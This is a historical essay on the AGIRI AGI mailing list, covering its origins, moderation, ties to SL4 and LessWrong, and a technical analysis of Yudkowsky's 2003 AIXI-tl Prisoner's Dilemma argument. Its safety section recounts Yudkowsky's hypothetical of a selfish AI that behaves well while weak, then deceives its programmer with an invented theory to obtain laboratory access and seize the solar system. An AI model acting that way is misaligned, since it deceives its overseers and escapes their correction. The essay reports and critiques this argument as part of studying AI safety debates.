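# The AGI mailing list at AGIRI: early online debate on building and securing AGI

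## What was the AGI list, who ran it, and how did it relate to SL4 and the AGI conferences?

The AGI mailing list is an email forum for people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of problems at about the human level or above, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had moved into the software business, was running it by late 2002 in connection with his small non-profit, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI). Subscribers compared designs and argued about how soon any of them might work. They also argued about danger, chiefly with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who told Goertzel that he was not yet ready to build an AGI. In 2003 Yudkowsky attacked AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of a near-ideal agent, on the list. At the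 same time, subscribers were debating whether a theory of safety had to come before building. In later years Richard Loosemore argued that ordinary engineering might not be able to produce intelligence at all.

### Goertzel, Yudkowsky and AGIRI

Goertzel started university at 15 and AI research at 16, but took his doctorate in mathematics. He told Luke Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that the AI computer science departments pursued in the 1980s had little to do with what he privately called "real AI". He taught in several university departments before he left for industry. Novamente was the name of both his AGI design and the firm that developed it. The design succeeded an earlier engine at a company called Webmind, and combined a probabilistic logic with an algorithm that learned small programs. OpenCog is its open-source successor.

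Yudkowsky was concerned with the consequences of AGI, and in particular with what he called Friendliness, meaning that an AI is good for humans and stays so as it grows more capable. He founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He and Goertzel were opponents on the list, but their institutions had close ties. Goertzel was an adviser to MIRI when Muehlhauser, then its director, interviewed him, and the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* episode describes him as a former director of research there.

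In 2004, AGIRI existed largely to raise money for a single AGI design, Novamente. Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, described it as "the nonprofit side of the Novamente project" and admitted that it had not been very active. He wanted to revive it because Novamente was funded by consulting work in narrow AI, which brought in too little to build an AGI at a tolerable speed. David Hart, who was working with him on the institute, had just announced a drive to raise $80,000. The money was meant to fund a version of Novamente, due by the end of 2005, that could control a body in a simulated world and interact with other agents there, both physically and in language. Hart was also looking for programmers, paid or unpaid.

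Some accounts put AGIRI's founding in 2001, which is possible but unconfirmed. Goertzel does not mention the founding in his history of the period, where he writes that he gave no real thought to building a community until about 2002 because the idea had seemed hopeless. That conflicts with the 2001 date if AGIRI began as a community organisation, but not if it began as the charitable arm of his own engineering project, which is how he described it in 2004.

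### Where the term came from

The list shares its name with a book. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers with ambitions beyond narrow AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in a sense, so he asked friends by email for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not much love the name but preferred it to the other suggestions.

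The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for roughly the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built very good chess programs. They also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis John Searle had made famous, about whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" also had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, which IQ tests are supposed to measure.

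Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in passing in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks. Goertzel learned of this only some years after choosing his title. The usage that spread came from Goertzel's book and his later promotion of the term.

Peter Voss, another AGI entrepreneur, recalls that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together some time after 2000 (*Origin of the Term AGI*, 2019). In December 2001 Voss was already inviting people to workshops in California on his new company's "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)". Lorrey (2001) quoted the announcement in full on 24 December in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*. Goertzel was still using the term "Real AI" on 28 February 2002, when he advertised for collaborators in *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002). By 20 May he had written a set of questions for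 comparing approaches to "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which he circulated for comment in *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002).

Those dates fit Goertzel's recollection that he adopted the term in "2002 or so", but they mean Voss was using it publicly some months earlier. Perhaps the round of emails took place in 2001 and Goertzel's memory is slightly off. Goertzel has since acknowledged that Legg and Voss may each believe they invented the term. In both versions, Legg was involved and Goertzel did not coin the term alone.

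### When the list began and how it ran

The AGI list was running by 2 November 2002, when Goertzel was debating the definition of intelligence there. The messages in that thread carry the footer of Listbox, the commercial service that hosted the list. Goertzel has written on his website that he started the list in 2004, along with a second list for discussing the Singularity, but that date must be wrong for the AGI list, as is the "mid-2000s" sometimes given. The web page for *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), the paper that set out AIXI, independently confirms the earlier date with a link to discussion "in the AGI mailing list (2002, 2003)". Yudkowsky's exchange with Goertzel about AIXI-tl also dates from 2003.

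Goertzel gets dates wrong elsewhere too. He twice says he first met Gubrud at the second AGI conference, but dates the conference to 2009 in one account and 2010 in the other. The 2004 date he gives may be correct for the Singularity list, which is otherwise undated.

The first message on the AGI list is harder to date. Unless the list began under another name, it is unlikely to be much older than Goertzel's adoption of the term "AGI", and his May 2002 questionnaire is in the archive of a different list, SL4. The best guess seems to be that the AGI list started between spring and November 2002.

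Subscribers wrote to one address, and Listbox sent each message to everyone else on the list. Listbox kept a public archive, with an RSS feed by 2008, and the independent site mail-archive.com kept its own copies. For a time, joining the list was harder than reading it, because the subscription page was on a website that went offline and Goertzel did not put up a replacement for years. The list moved to Topicbox, another hosting service, sometime between the end of December 2013, when messages still had Listbox footers, and October 2024, when the neural network theorist Stephen Grossberg (2024) was explaining to a subscriber there why his adaptive resonance theory avoids certain problems of deep learning.

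John Rose was one of the AGI list's administrators and also moderated it. The principles he followed as moderator cannot be established because no written rules or warnings from the list's owners have been found. The Singularity list, named after a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict, is also poorly documented. Its moderators were Giulio Prisco and Amara Angelica of Kurzweil's news site KurzweilAI.net. It was presumably meant for discussing the aftermath of AGI, so that the AGI list could focus on design, but much discussion of the aftermath still took place on the AGI list.

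A quarrel from July 2008 suggests how lightly the list was moderated. It concerned forward and backward chaining, two ways a program can use if-then rules. In forward chaining, the program starts from known facts and works out what follows from them. In backward chaining, it starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts that would support it. One message had suggested that, without an order in time, the difference might be somewhat arbitrary. Loosemore replied that this was incorrect, and later attributed the mistake to a subscriber named Jim Bromer. Ed Porter said that he had written the sentence, and took offence. After Mark Waser sided with Loosemore, Porter (2008) told Waser that he generally did not read Waser's posts because he found them poorly reasoned and too concerned with ego, and that he skipped many of Loosemore's for the same reason.

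The same morning Abram Demski sent a clarifying example. Suppose an alarm sounds if and only if there is a fire. Given either fact, a forward chainer infers the other. To determine whether the alarm is sounding, a backward chainer checks for a fire. The two procedures differ even though the implication runs both ways. Porter replied asking for a more exact definition. No moderator appears in the exchange.

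### The Bethesda workshop and the conferences

Goertzel says he would never have thought of running a conference without a push from Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. Klein had come to Maryland to film Goertzel for a documentary, and Goertzel persuaded him that a good way to reach immortality was to build AGI systems and use them to research the biology of life extension. In 2005 the two began working together, and Klein tried to raise money for Goertzel's research. After some time without success with investors, Klein decided that AGI as a whole needed a higher profile before anyone would fund a single project.

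AGIRI held its workshop on 20 and 21 May 2006 in North Bethesda, Maryland. Klein handled the logistics, and Goertzel found the speakers in what he told Muehlhauser was a fairly small social network. They made attendance free to lose as few of the right people as possible, and covered the costs from their own limited funds, with Klein paying the larger share. The programme included a panel on how soon AGI might arrive.

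The blogger LaBlogga (2006) wrote about the workshop on its second day, in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, and was both encouraged and impatient. LaBlogga paired the workshop with the Singularity Summit, held at Stanford a week earlier, and noted that the two events had featured many of the key people in both movements. But LaBlogga also saw people thinking in isolation, often without a shared vocabulary, and theorists with a bias against doing anything. LaBlogga suggested a regular series of working meetings, modeled on an engineering society's technical committees, to produce a roadmap.

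Goertzel drew a more hopeful lesson. The workshop convinced him that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and in some cases AGI projects, which they kept quiet about for fear of damaging their reputations, and that an audience was waiting for somebody to make the subject respectable. The first full conference, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series has been annual since. The AGI Society's *The AGI Conference Series* (2026) lists Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Hutter among past speakers.

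In the early years he built up the conference series by writing individually to researchers he thought sympathetic, some of whom he knew only from their papers, and asking them to submit work. Later he drew in people who would not have called themselves AGI researchers by inviting them to give keynote speeches. He also insisted that the conferences favour no particular approach. He thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one method of reaching it.

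Goertzel does not mention the AGI discussion list in his account. The mailing list he does mention was a set of addresses for publicity, which the organisers compiled partly by searching conference websites for people with related papers. The discussion list probably helped a little, since it reached people who already cared about the subject and carried conference notices, such as the call for papers for AGI-13 in Beijing, which appeared there in the autumn of 2012. Any larger role is conjecture, and the credit for Bethesda goes to Goertzel's contacts and Klein's legwork.

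### SL4 and LessWrong

SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was an older mailing list than the AGI list and covered superhuman AI, transhumanism and risks to human survival. It grew out of the Extropians' list and carried its first message on 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky was its leading figure. SL4's members were mostly interested in what would happen once machines surpassed people, whereas Goertzel, in a 2002 thread, referred to the "serious AGI designers/builders" on his own list. Some of those builders were guarded about their views. In the same thread, James Rogers hinted at reservations about Hutter's mathematics, then apologised for not being at liberty to explain them. Goertzel replied that in that case it was not a very interesting topic of conversation.

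Many people read both lists, and Goertzel treated SL4 as a place to recruit. He posted his February 2002 advertisement there and used the list's own vocabulary, promising a "seed AI" (one that improves itself) that could start a "hard takeoff" (a very rapid rise past human ability). When Hart posted the $80,000 appeal to the AGI list in December 2004, Goertzel forwarded it to SL4 the next day and added an excerpt from the unfinished Novamente book. There he answered readers who found the design too complicated or thought it had too much built-in knowledge of how to reason. He also complained that neither society nor the AI profession supported work on AGI.

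The lists differed most in how their owners policed them. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. Its moderators preferred advanced topics to another round of the basics. Moderation could extend to bans, as when Yudkowsky banned Loosemore in 2006. Two years later Loosemore was still posting to the AGI list, as the quarrel over chaining shows. This helps historians, because his long argument with the AGI builders continued in a public archive.

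SL4 faded as LessWrong grew. LessWrong is a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, at first mainly for essays on reasoning well, and it took over much of SL4's subject matter. Someone who later proposed shutting SL4 down for good estimated that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active.

LessWrong readers could be harsh about the AGI list. One had thought it arrogant of Yudkowsky to say that most would-be builders of AGI were hopelessly unsuited to the task, but then looked at the list and reported being "filled with horror". The reader's main example was a post speculating that we might lose neurons at around age 12 because of "insufficiently precise dimensional tagging", and that once connections could form only in mathematically reasonable ways, a newborn would need little more than physics to become an AGI. The reader was most disturbed that Goertzel, whom they had admired six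 months earlier, kept replying to such posts.

One bad thread is weak evidence about the average quality of a list that ran for so many years, but it is consistent with Goertzel's declared policy. He told Muehlhauser that a field at so early a stage should be open to "pretty much any sensible perspective", and he seems to have been generous in deciding what counted as sensible on the open mailing list.

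LessWrong had its own weakness in technical discussion of AI, and some of its members knew it. When the site was about five years old, a commenter complained of having seen "very little nuts and bolts AI discussion" there. The commenter wrote that people on LessWrong could handle the philosophy, but hardly anyone seemed able to read through Goertzel's design and say which known technical problem would make it fail, or which successful system it resembled. A second commenter agreed and wondered about leaving for a better community.

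The AGI list discussed the practical details of building AI. At the end of December 2013, a subscriber who was writing a planning program asked how a machine should pick the few features that matter to its current problem from all its sensory input. Another suggested autoencoders and explained them with a small example, in which a neural network with five inputs, three middle nodes and five outputs is trained to reproduce its inputs. Because everything has to pass through the three middle nodes, the network must find a compressed description of the data, which will tend to keep the most informative features. The output layer can then be discarded and the middle layer can feed the planner. Jim Bromer, still on the list five years after the argument about chaining, doubted that this solved the problem and asked whether the man who suggested it had ever written an autoencoder. The man said he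 had not, but that they were straightforward to implement.

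## Did Yudkowsky's 2003 argument show that AIXI-tl fails where humans succeed?

In 2003, subscribers to the AGI list also argued about AIXI, a machine that nobody could build. Yudkowsky told Goertzel that AIXI, as far as he could tell, could not solve "even in principle" some physically realisable problems that humans solve easily for maximum reward. Goertzel replied that he neither saw this nor believed it. Yudkowsky's evidence was a thread titled "Breaking AIXI-tl", in which AIXI-tl plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. His argument mostly holds for a single round, if one accepts a view of rational choice that many game theorists reject. But "even in principle" is too strong, because AIXI can learn over repeated rounds that its copy's moves match its own.

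### How AIXI and AIXI-tl choose

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a text that dates from January 2003, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action $a$, and the environment returns a percept $x$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r$. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can up to a final cycle $m$. It starts out knowing only that some computable process generates the environment's behaviour. In slightly simplified notation, AIXI's choice in cycle $k$ is

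$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Because each extra bit halves the weight, AIXI favors simple explanations. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, print exactly the percepts in question, including all those the agent has already received. AIXI learns through this condition, since a program is dropped as soon as its output differs from what the agent received.

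The bracket adds up the rewards in one possible future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from cycle $m$. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum represents the agent taking the best action available at that point.

Nobody can run AIXI, because no algorithm can work out what every program will eventually print. One can approximate AIXI's choice more and more closely, but never be sure of having reached it.

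AIXI-tl, Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI, searches through policies, which are programs that read the history and output an action and an estimate of their future reward. In a setup stage, it checks every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the policies of at most $l$ bits that provably never overestimate that reward, as measured by AIXI's own expected reward. In each cycle, it runs each remaining policy for at most $t$ steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

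AIXI-tl tries about $2^l$ programs, so each cycle takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100, AIXI-tl needs roughly $10^{30}$ times as long as any program it considers. It is therefore much too slow to be one of those programs, although its code can be short.

Members of the AGI list knew about this computational burden. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of messages on Hutter's website, one member explained that the huge constant factor came from trying every other program before finding the best. Another thought the exponent might be small enough in practice to allow human-level AGI on silicon.

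Hutter proved that AIXI-tl is at least as intelligent as any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof of its honesty. Here, one policy is more "intelligent" than another if it can always justify a higher estimate of future reward. The proof seems to imply that AIXI-tl would do at least as well as a human with the same limits on any task scored by reward. Yudkowsky accepted this for a wide range of tasks, as his answer to Legg shows, but thought he had found an exception.

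### Legg's guess

Yudkowsky required his challenge to be intuitively fair and physically realisable, and to have important analogues in the real world. A human had to be able to solve it by rational reasoning that AIXI-tl could not use. Success had to depend on reward alone, so that nobody could attribute AIXI-tl's failure to a dispute about Friendliness.

Legg guessed that the challenge would give AIXI a series of mathematical statements, some like Gödel's, and reward it each time it correctly judged whether one was true. He suspected that this was too close to the physicist Roger Penrose's argument, based on Gödel's theorem, that human minds can do what computers cannot. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had something else in mind and explained why Legg's guess would not work.

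Gödel constructed a statement that is true but unprovable in a formal system such as *Principia Mathematica*, provided that the system is consistent. Humans cannot deduce that the system is consistent. They believe it by induction, because nobody has found a contradiction, and AIXI-tl can also do induction. If it lost reward for misjudging a Gödel statement, it would look for a better rule and eventually find the procedure the examiner used to mark answers as true. Yudkowsky expected AIXI-tl to beat humans easily at this game. A person who had won many rounds by answering "true" might even give that answer to a statement constructed to be false if that person affirmed it.

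### One round against a copy

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky explained the principle to Goertzel and another subscriber, Wei Dai, without giving payoffs, so the arithmetic here is a reconstruction with typical numbers.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, copy 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, copy 0 | 2 each |

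Suppose the agent expects its copy to cooperate with some fixed probability $p$. Cooperating then earns $3p$ on average, while defecting earns $5p+2(1-p) = 3p+2$. Defecting is better by 2 whatever $p$ is, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

Yudkowsky's rational human instead reasons that the other player, an exact copy in the same position, will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each and 2 each. This reasoning doesn't depend on kindness. His later essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the opponent a machine that cares only about paperclips, to rule out sympathy as a reason for cooperating.

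Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality", and Dai doubted that game theorists accepted it. Yudkowsky answered with Dai's definition of expected utility, which weights each possible state of the world by its probability if the agent chooses a given action. When two decision processes are alike, mutual cooperation is much more probable given that one of them cooperates. From this he derived his "Golden Law", which says that an agent should evaluate an action as the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. He told Goertzel that AIXI could not handle such "Golden correlations".

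In Hutter's formula, the action is an input to the environment program. The program can react to an action, but AIXI does not treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar machine is choosing at the same moment. In addition, none of AIXI-tl's policies can simulate the copy, because the copy needs about $2^l$ times as long as a policy is allowed. A fixed $p is therefore a reasonable model of how AIXI-tl would evaluate a single round, but nobody has derived its actual move from the full definition.

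None of this contradicts Hutter's theorem, which compares policies on the same history. Here the human plays a human and AIXI-tl plays AIXI-tl, so they face different opponents. A human who took AIXI-tl's place and cooperated would get 0. The contest is fair if only the rules have to be the same, which is probably what Yudkowsky meant by "intuitively fair", but not if the environments must also match.

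Yudkowsky also had no evidence that humans would succeed, only an argument about what a rational person should do. Nobody has an exact copy to play against, and a person who agreed with the game theorists might well defect against one.

### What repetition changes

If the same two copies play many times, with identical inputs and no randomness, their moves always match. From the agent's side, the game then looks like a simple machine that gives a reward of 3 for cooperation and 2 for defection. A very short program can describe that machine, so it is among the environments AIXI considers from the start. AIXI only needs to detect that the moves match, not work out why.

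How soon the agent would cooperate depends on how plausible it finds this "mirror" hypothesis. Suppose it gives the mirror a weight of $w$ and otherwise expects a copy that always defects. In a single round, cooperating gains 1 if the mirror hypothesis is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so cooperating is worthwhile only if $w$ is above 2/3. With $N$ rounds to play, the agent can cooperate once as a test and go back to defecting if the test fails. The possible gain is now $N$ and the possible loss is still 2, so the test is worthwhile if $w$ is above $2/(N+2)$. For 98 rounds, the threshold is 2 per cent. The copy runs the same test in the same round, so both get 3.

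Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give formal support for part of this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They consider an environment that returns each of the agent's actions as its next reward. AIXI's mixture of hypotheses gives this environment a fixed positive weight whatever the agent does, so AIXI will eventually predict these rewards correctly for the actions it takes. The same reasoning applies to a copy whose moves always match the agent's.

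The weak point is the phrase "on the actions it takes". Two agents that begin by defecting and never try anything else will get 2 every time. The mirror hypothesis and the hypothesis that the copy always defects both predict this record, so further defection can never distinguish them. Hutter recognised the general problem that accurate predictions along the actual history do not guarantee that the agent's choices become optimal.

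The starting weights also matter, and they depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a bad enough choice of language can bring AIXI's score on a standard measure of intelligence arbitrarily close to the minimum. So AIXI can learn to cooperate with its copy, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Yudkowsky could fairly answer that repetition changes the problem, since reciprocity can support cooperation in a repeated game even between strangers, and the human in his example needs no practice rounds. That reply defends the one-round example but gives up the broader claim. It leaves a narrower one, that AIXI-tl probably fails to use a particular kind of evidence when it has no chance to learn from experience.

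*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a different game that avoids the dispute about rational choice. The player sees a random-looking string, presses one of two buttons, and then sees a second string that produces the first when put through SHA-512, a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. One button always pays a dollar and the other never does. A human ignores the strings and presses the paying button. An agent that has to explain everything it sees has difficulty, because no fast program can work out the second string from the first. The example seems to depend on how one limits AIXI, however, because an agent whose hypotheses treated the second string as random noise could still learn which button pays.

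### AIXI as part of its own world

Writers on LessWrong later turned the argument about copies into a more general criticism. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a "Cartesian barrier" between the agent's reasoning and the world it reasons about, through which only percepts and actions can pass. But a real AIXI-tl would be a physical object that its surroundings could affect in other ways, such as by damaging it. *AIXI and Existential Despair* predicts that a physical approximation of AIXI might learn enough about the world to doubt that its decisions had any effect, and then begin to behave erratically.

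Defenders of AIXI replied that its updating rule could learn much more than the critics allowed. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that contain a computable approximation of AIXI, and even worlds that will stop responding to AIXI's actions and start responding to the approximation's. One defender thought that a good enough physics simulation containing a simulated AIXI would remove the barrier, but then realized that it would not. The simulation can compute what reaches the simulated machine's inputs, but it still has to wait for the real AIXI to supply the output. A critic in another exchange agreed that the updating rule might learn the relevant facts, and maintained only that ever better approximations of AIXI would not amount to AGI.

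Specialists have since accepted the basic diagnosis. Wyeth and Hutter call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already gone to the opposite extreme with its most radical model, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

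AIXI faces two separate problems in cooperating with its copy. First, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Second, even an agent that could represent its copy might treat the copy's move as independent of its own.

Researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, solved the problem of representation with "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same oracle. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle may answer at random. Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used such an oracle to define a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, and published it in 2015 in the AGI conference proceedings, which Goertzel co-edited. Later work showed that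 one can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, so this version is in one respect easier to compute than the original. Wyeth and Hutter think it deserves more attention, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

An agent that can represent its copy can still defect. Under suitable conditions, agents that predict each other correctly and respond optimally approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own move. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. This supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis that the fault lay in how AIXI makes decisions.

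Yudkowsky also co-authored *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studied programs that play a single round after reading each other's source code. A program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate also cooperates with a copy of itself. Such programs need access to the opponent's code, which the players in the 2003 challenge did not necessarily have.

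Predicting one's own actions is not enough either. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It learns to predict its own actions and improves on them one step at a time. But it assumes at the outset that its policy and its environment are independent, so it does not treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. Its behaviour also provably converges to AIXI's, so it is unlikely to fix AIXI's defects.

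Wyeth and Hutter dropped the assumption of independence in their "joint AIXI", which applies one universal distribution to the whole record of actions and percepts. A hypothesis that predicted the agent's actions well gains weight, so an action becomes evidence about the world, much as Yudkowsky wanted. When they tested joint AIXI on the environment that echoes the agent's actions, its predictions kept falling short of certainty for some sequences of actions, even though the rule is very simple.

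The result is narrow. It relies on uncomputable sequences chosen by an adversary, so joint AIXI might never produce one itself. With its probabilities rescaled to add up to one, joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, including the echo. Whether this extends to environments with an element of chance is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also prove nothing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and joint AIXI is not the agent Yudkowsky criticized.

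The closest support for his example came later in 2025, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter. They study the same game, which they call the "Twin Prisoner's Dilemma". On the classical view, which separates an agent from its environment, defection is the only rational choice. Their "embedded" agents form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and predict their own actions along with everything else. When such an agent considers cooperating, it takes this as evidence that its twin will cooperate too, so it can cooperate for purely selfish reasons.

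Meulemans and colleagues also do not have to assume that similar agents act alike. This belief follows from the greater weight AIXI gives to shorter programs, because a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two different agents. Their agents use evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists consider only what an action causes, and one player's choice does not cause its twin's, so they would still defect and would not regard AIXI-tl's defection as a mistake.

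## Did AGI builders need a theory of safety before they built?

Yudkowsky's challenge to AIXI-tl was part of a larger dispute with Goertzel about how to make AGI safe. Goertzel expected builders to learn about the ethics of AGI by experimenting with real systems. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with badly chosen values might behave well during those experiments and turn on people only once it was too powerful to stop. This was a good reason to distrust a weak AI's apparent safety, but he did not show that disaster was likely, and his critics doubted that anyone could produce the guarantees he wanted.

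### The selfish AI

In 2003 Yudkowsky summarised Goertzel's position on the list and invited corrections. According to his summary, programmers would learn how to make an AI moral by raising a young AI, giving it feedback on moral questions and discovering the deeper issues as they went. An informal theory would be enough to start with, since the really hard part was making AI work at all.

Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it understated his uncertainty. He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be enough, and thought it might someday become clear that builders needed a systematic one. He could not yet tell whether they did, or whether anyone knew enough about AGI to write one. He expected to find out mainly through experiments, and noted that Legg had higher hopes for mathematics.

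Yudkowsky thought Goertzel's plan was circular, because Goertzel was relying on experience to show whether he needed a theory, but would need a theory to know whether experience would give any warning. Yudkowsky argued that with some basic errors, the AI would behave as the programmer expected until it was too late, and that the programmer would meanwhile solve some real problems and feel encouraged.

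In his example, a programmer mistakenly believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. This programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation pays. While the AI is young, it gets most of its information from the programmer, who punishes it whenever it misbehaves. So it cooperates for selfish reasons, which is what the programmer thinks should happen.

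Eventually the AI becomes clever enough to see that both beliefs are false. Its intelligence is growing faster than the programmer thinks, and it would gain more by turning humans into computing hardware than by trading with them. It also understands deception, because the programmer had to explain deception to show why cooperation is worthwhile. It invents a plausible theory of a rich shared economy and presents this as its current thinking. Knowing that the programmer expects at most another Einstein, it offers to design a much better antibiotic if it may experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the whole solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky thought this would take much less time, but chose a year because Goertzel disagreed with him about how fast an AI could improve itself.

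A record of good behaviour may be weak evidence that an AI is benevolent. Suppose a programmer thinks an AI is equally likely to be benevolent or selfish, and that either kind would cooperate while it is weak. However often the programmer sees it cooperate during that time, the odds stay at one to one.

The story is less convincing as an account of how a real project would fail. Its programmer chose selfishness, which Goertzel was not proposing. The AI is also already far cleverer than the person it is lying to when it tells its first lie. If its intelligence grew slowly, it might notice the programmer's mistakes while it still lied badly enough that the programmer might catch it. Goertzel expected slower growth than Yudkowsky did, so he had more reason to expect a warning.

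### The "critical string" and the missing estimate

Yudkowsky also argued that nobody could get an AI's morality right by accident, because the best possible AI morality contains a "critical string" of information too long to arise by chance. In his view, builders could obtain it only by transferring it from existing humans or by repeating human evolution with impossible precision. He didn't say how long the string was, but a random draw would produce a particular 1,000-bit string about once in $10^{301}$ attempts.

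He thought finding values that were merely good enough to keep humanity alive would be almost as hard. More strings would qualify, and some would be shorter, but all would still be too long to arise by chance. A designer would need just as much theory to write one deliberately.

Goertzel, however, planned to raise an AI among human teachers, which is an attempt to transfer the string from existing humans rather than draw values at random. Yudkowsky's own argument allows this. It implies that the information has to come from people, but does not establish that builders need a theory to pass it on.

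Goertzel mainly objected that nothing in Yudkowsky's published writings ruled out a significant chance of success by accident, or gave him a basis for even an intuitive estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He agreed that AI morality was a deep problem, credited Yudkowsky with demonstrating this, and accepted that a silent catastrophe could happen.

Yudkowsky conceded the first point, saying that his conclusion came from a "vast body of unpublished theory" that he could not explain in anything shorter than a book. On the second, he answered that no one could formally prove the outcome because it depended on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make. He said that every mistake about AI morality he had come across so far could lead to this type of failure.

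Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to treat him like an expert in a distant field, by checking the conclusions that could be checked and using the results to decide how far to trust the rest. The AIXI-tl challenge was meant as one such check, but it is a poor one for this claim. Finding a flaw in how a formal agent plays against its copy shows skill with formal agents, but it is little evidence of how often a real AGI project would end in disaster. Yudkowsky's own example of a distant field was international politics, where he could not tell which experts to trust and ended up "not knowing". Goertzel could reasonably have ended up just as unsure about whether to trust Yudkowsky.

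Goertzel had no estimate of the probability of disaster either, and with human survival at stake, even a modest probability would matter. Yudkowsky's practical request was milder than his rhetoric. He asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and that Goertzel had missed this. Goertzel would not have to stop work on Novamente, only admit that he was not yet ready to create an AI more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky said he had taken one such loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

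Yudkowsky chose AIXI because it is completely defined, so nobody can escape a criticism by promising a better version later. Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. He was writing quickly between other tasks and had a funding meeting in half an hour. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in spare moments was little guide to what his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better. Yudkowsky answered that being overworked does not protect anyone from the consequences of a mistake, and that anyone who knew how to make Novamente safe would immediately see what AIXI lacked. He did not give the promised demonstration in that message.

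### Hibbard and the smiley faces

In a 2001 journal article, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to transfer values from people to machines. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their source of reward. The complex machines would use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever has earned it reward.

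In a draft book chapter on AI and existential risk, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of a mistake. He asked whether a sufficiently powerful AI of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also cited the often-told story of a US Army neural network that learned to recognise cloudy days instead of camouflaged tanks. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using such a network, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do. They argued about this in June 2006, in messages sent to the AGI list, SL4 and two transhumanist lists.

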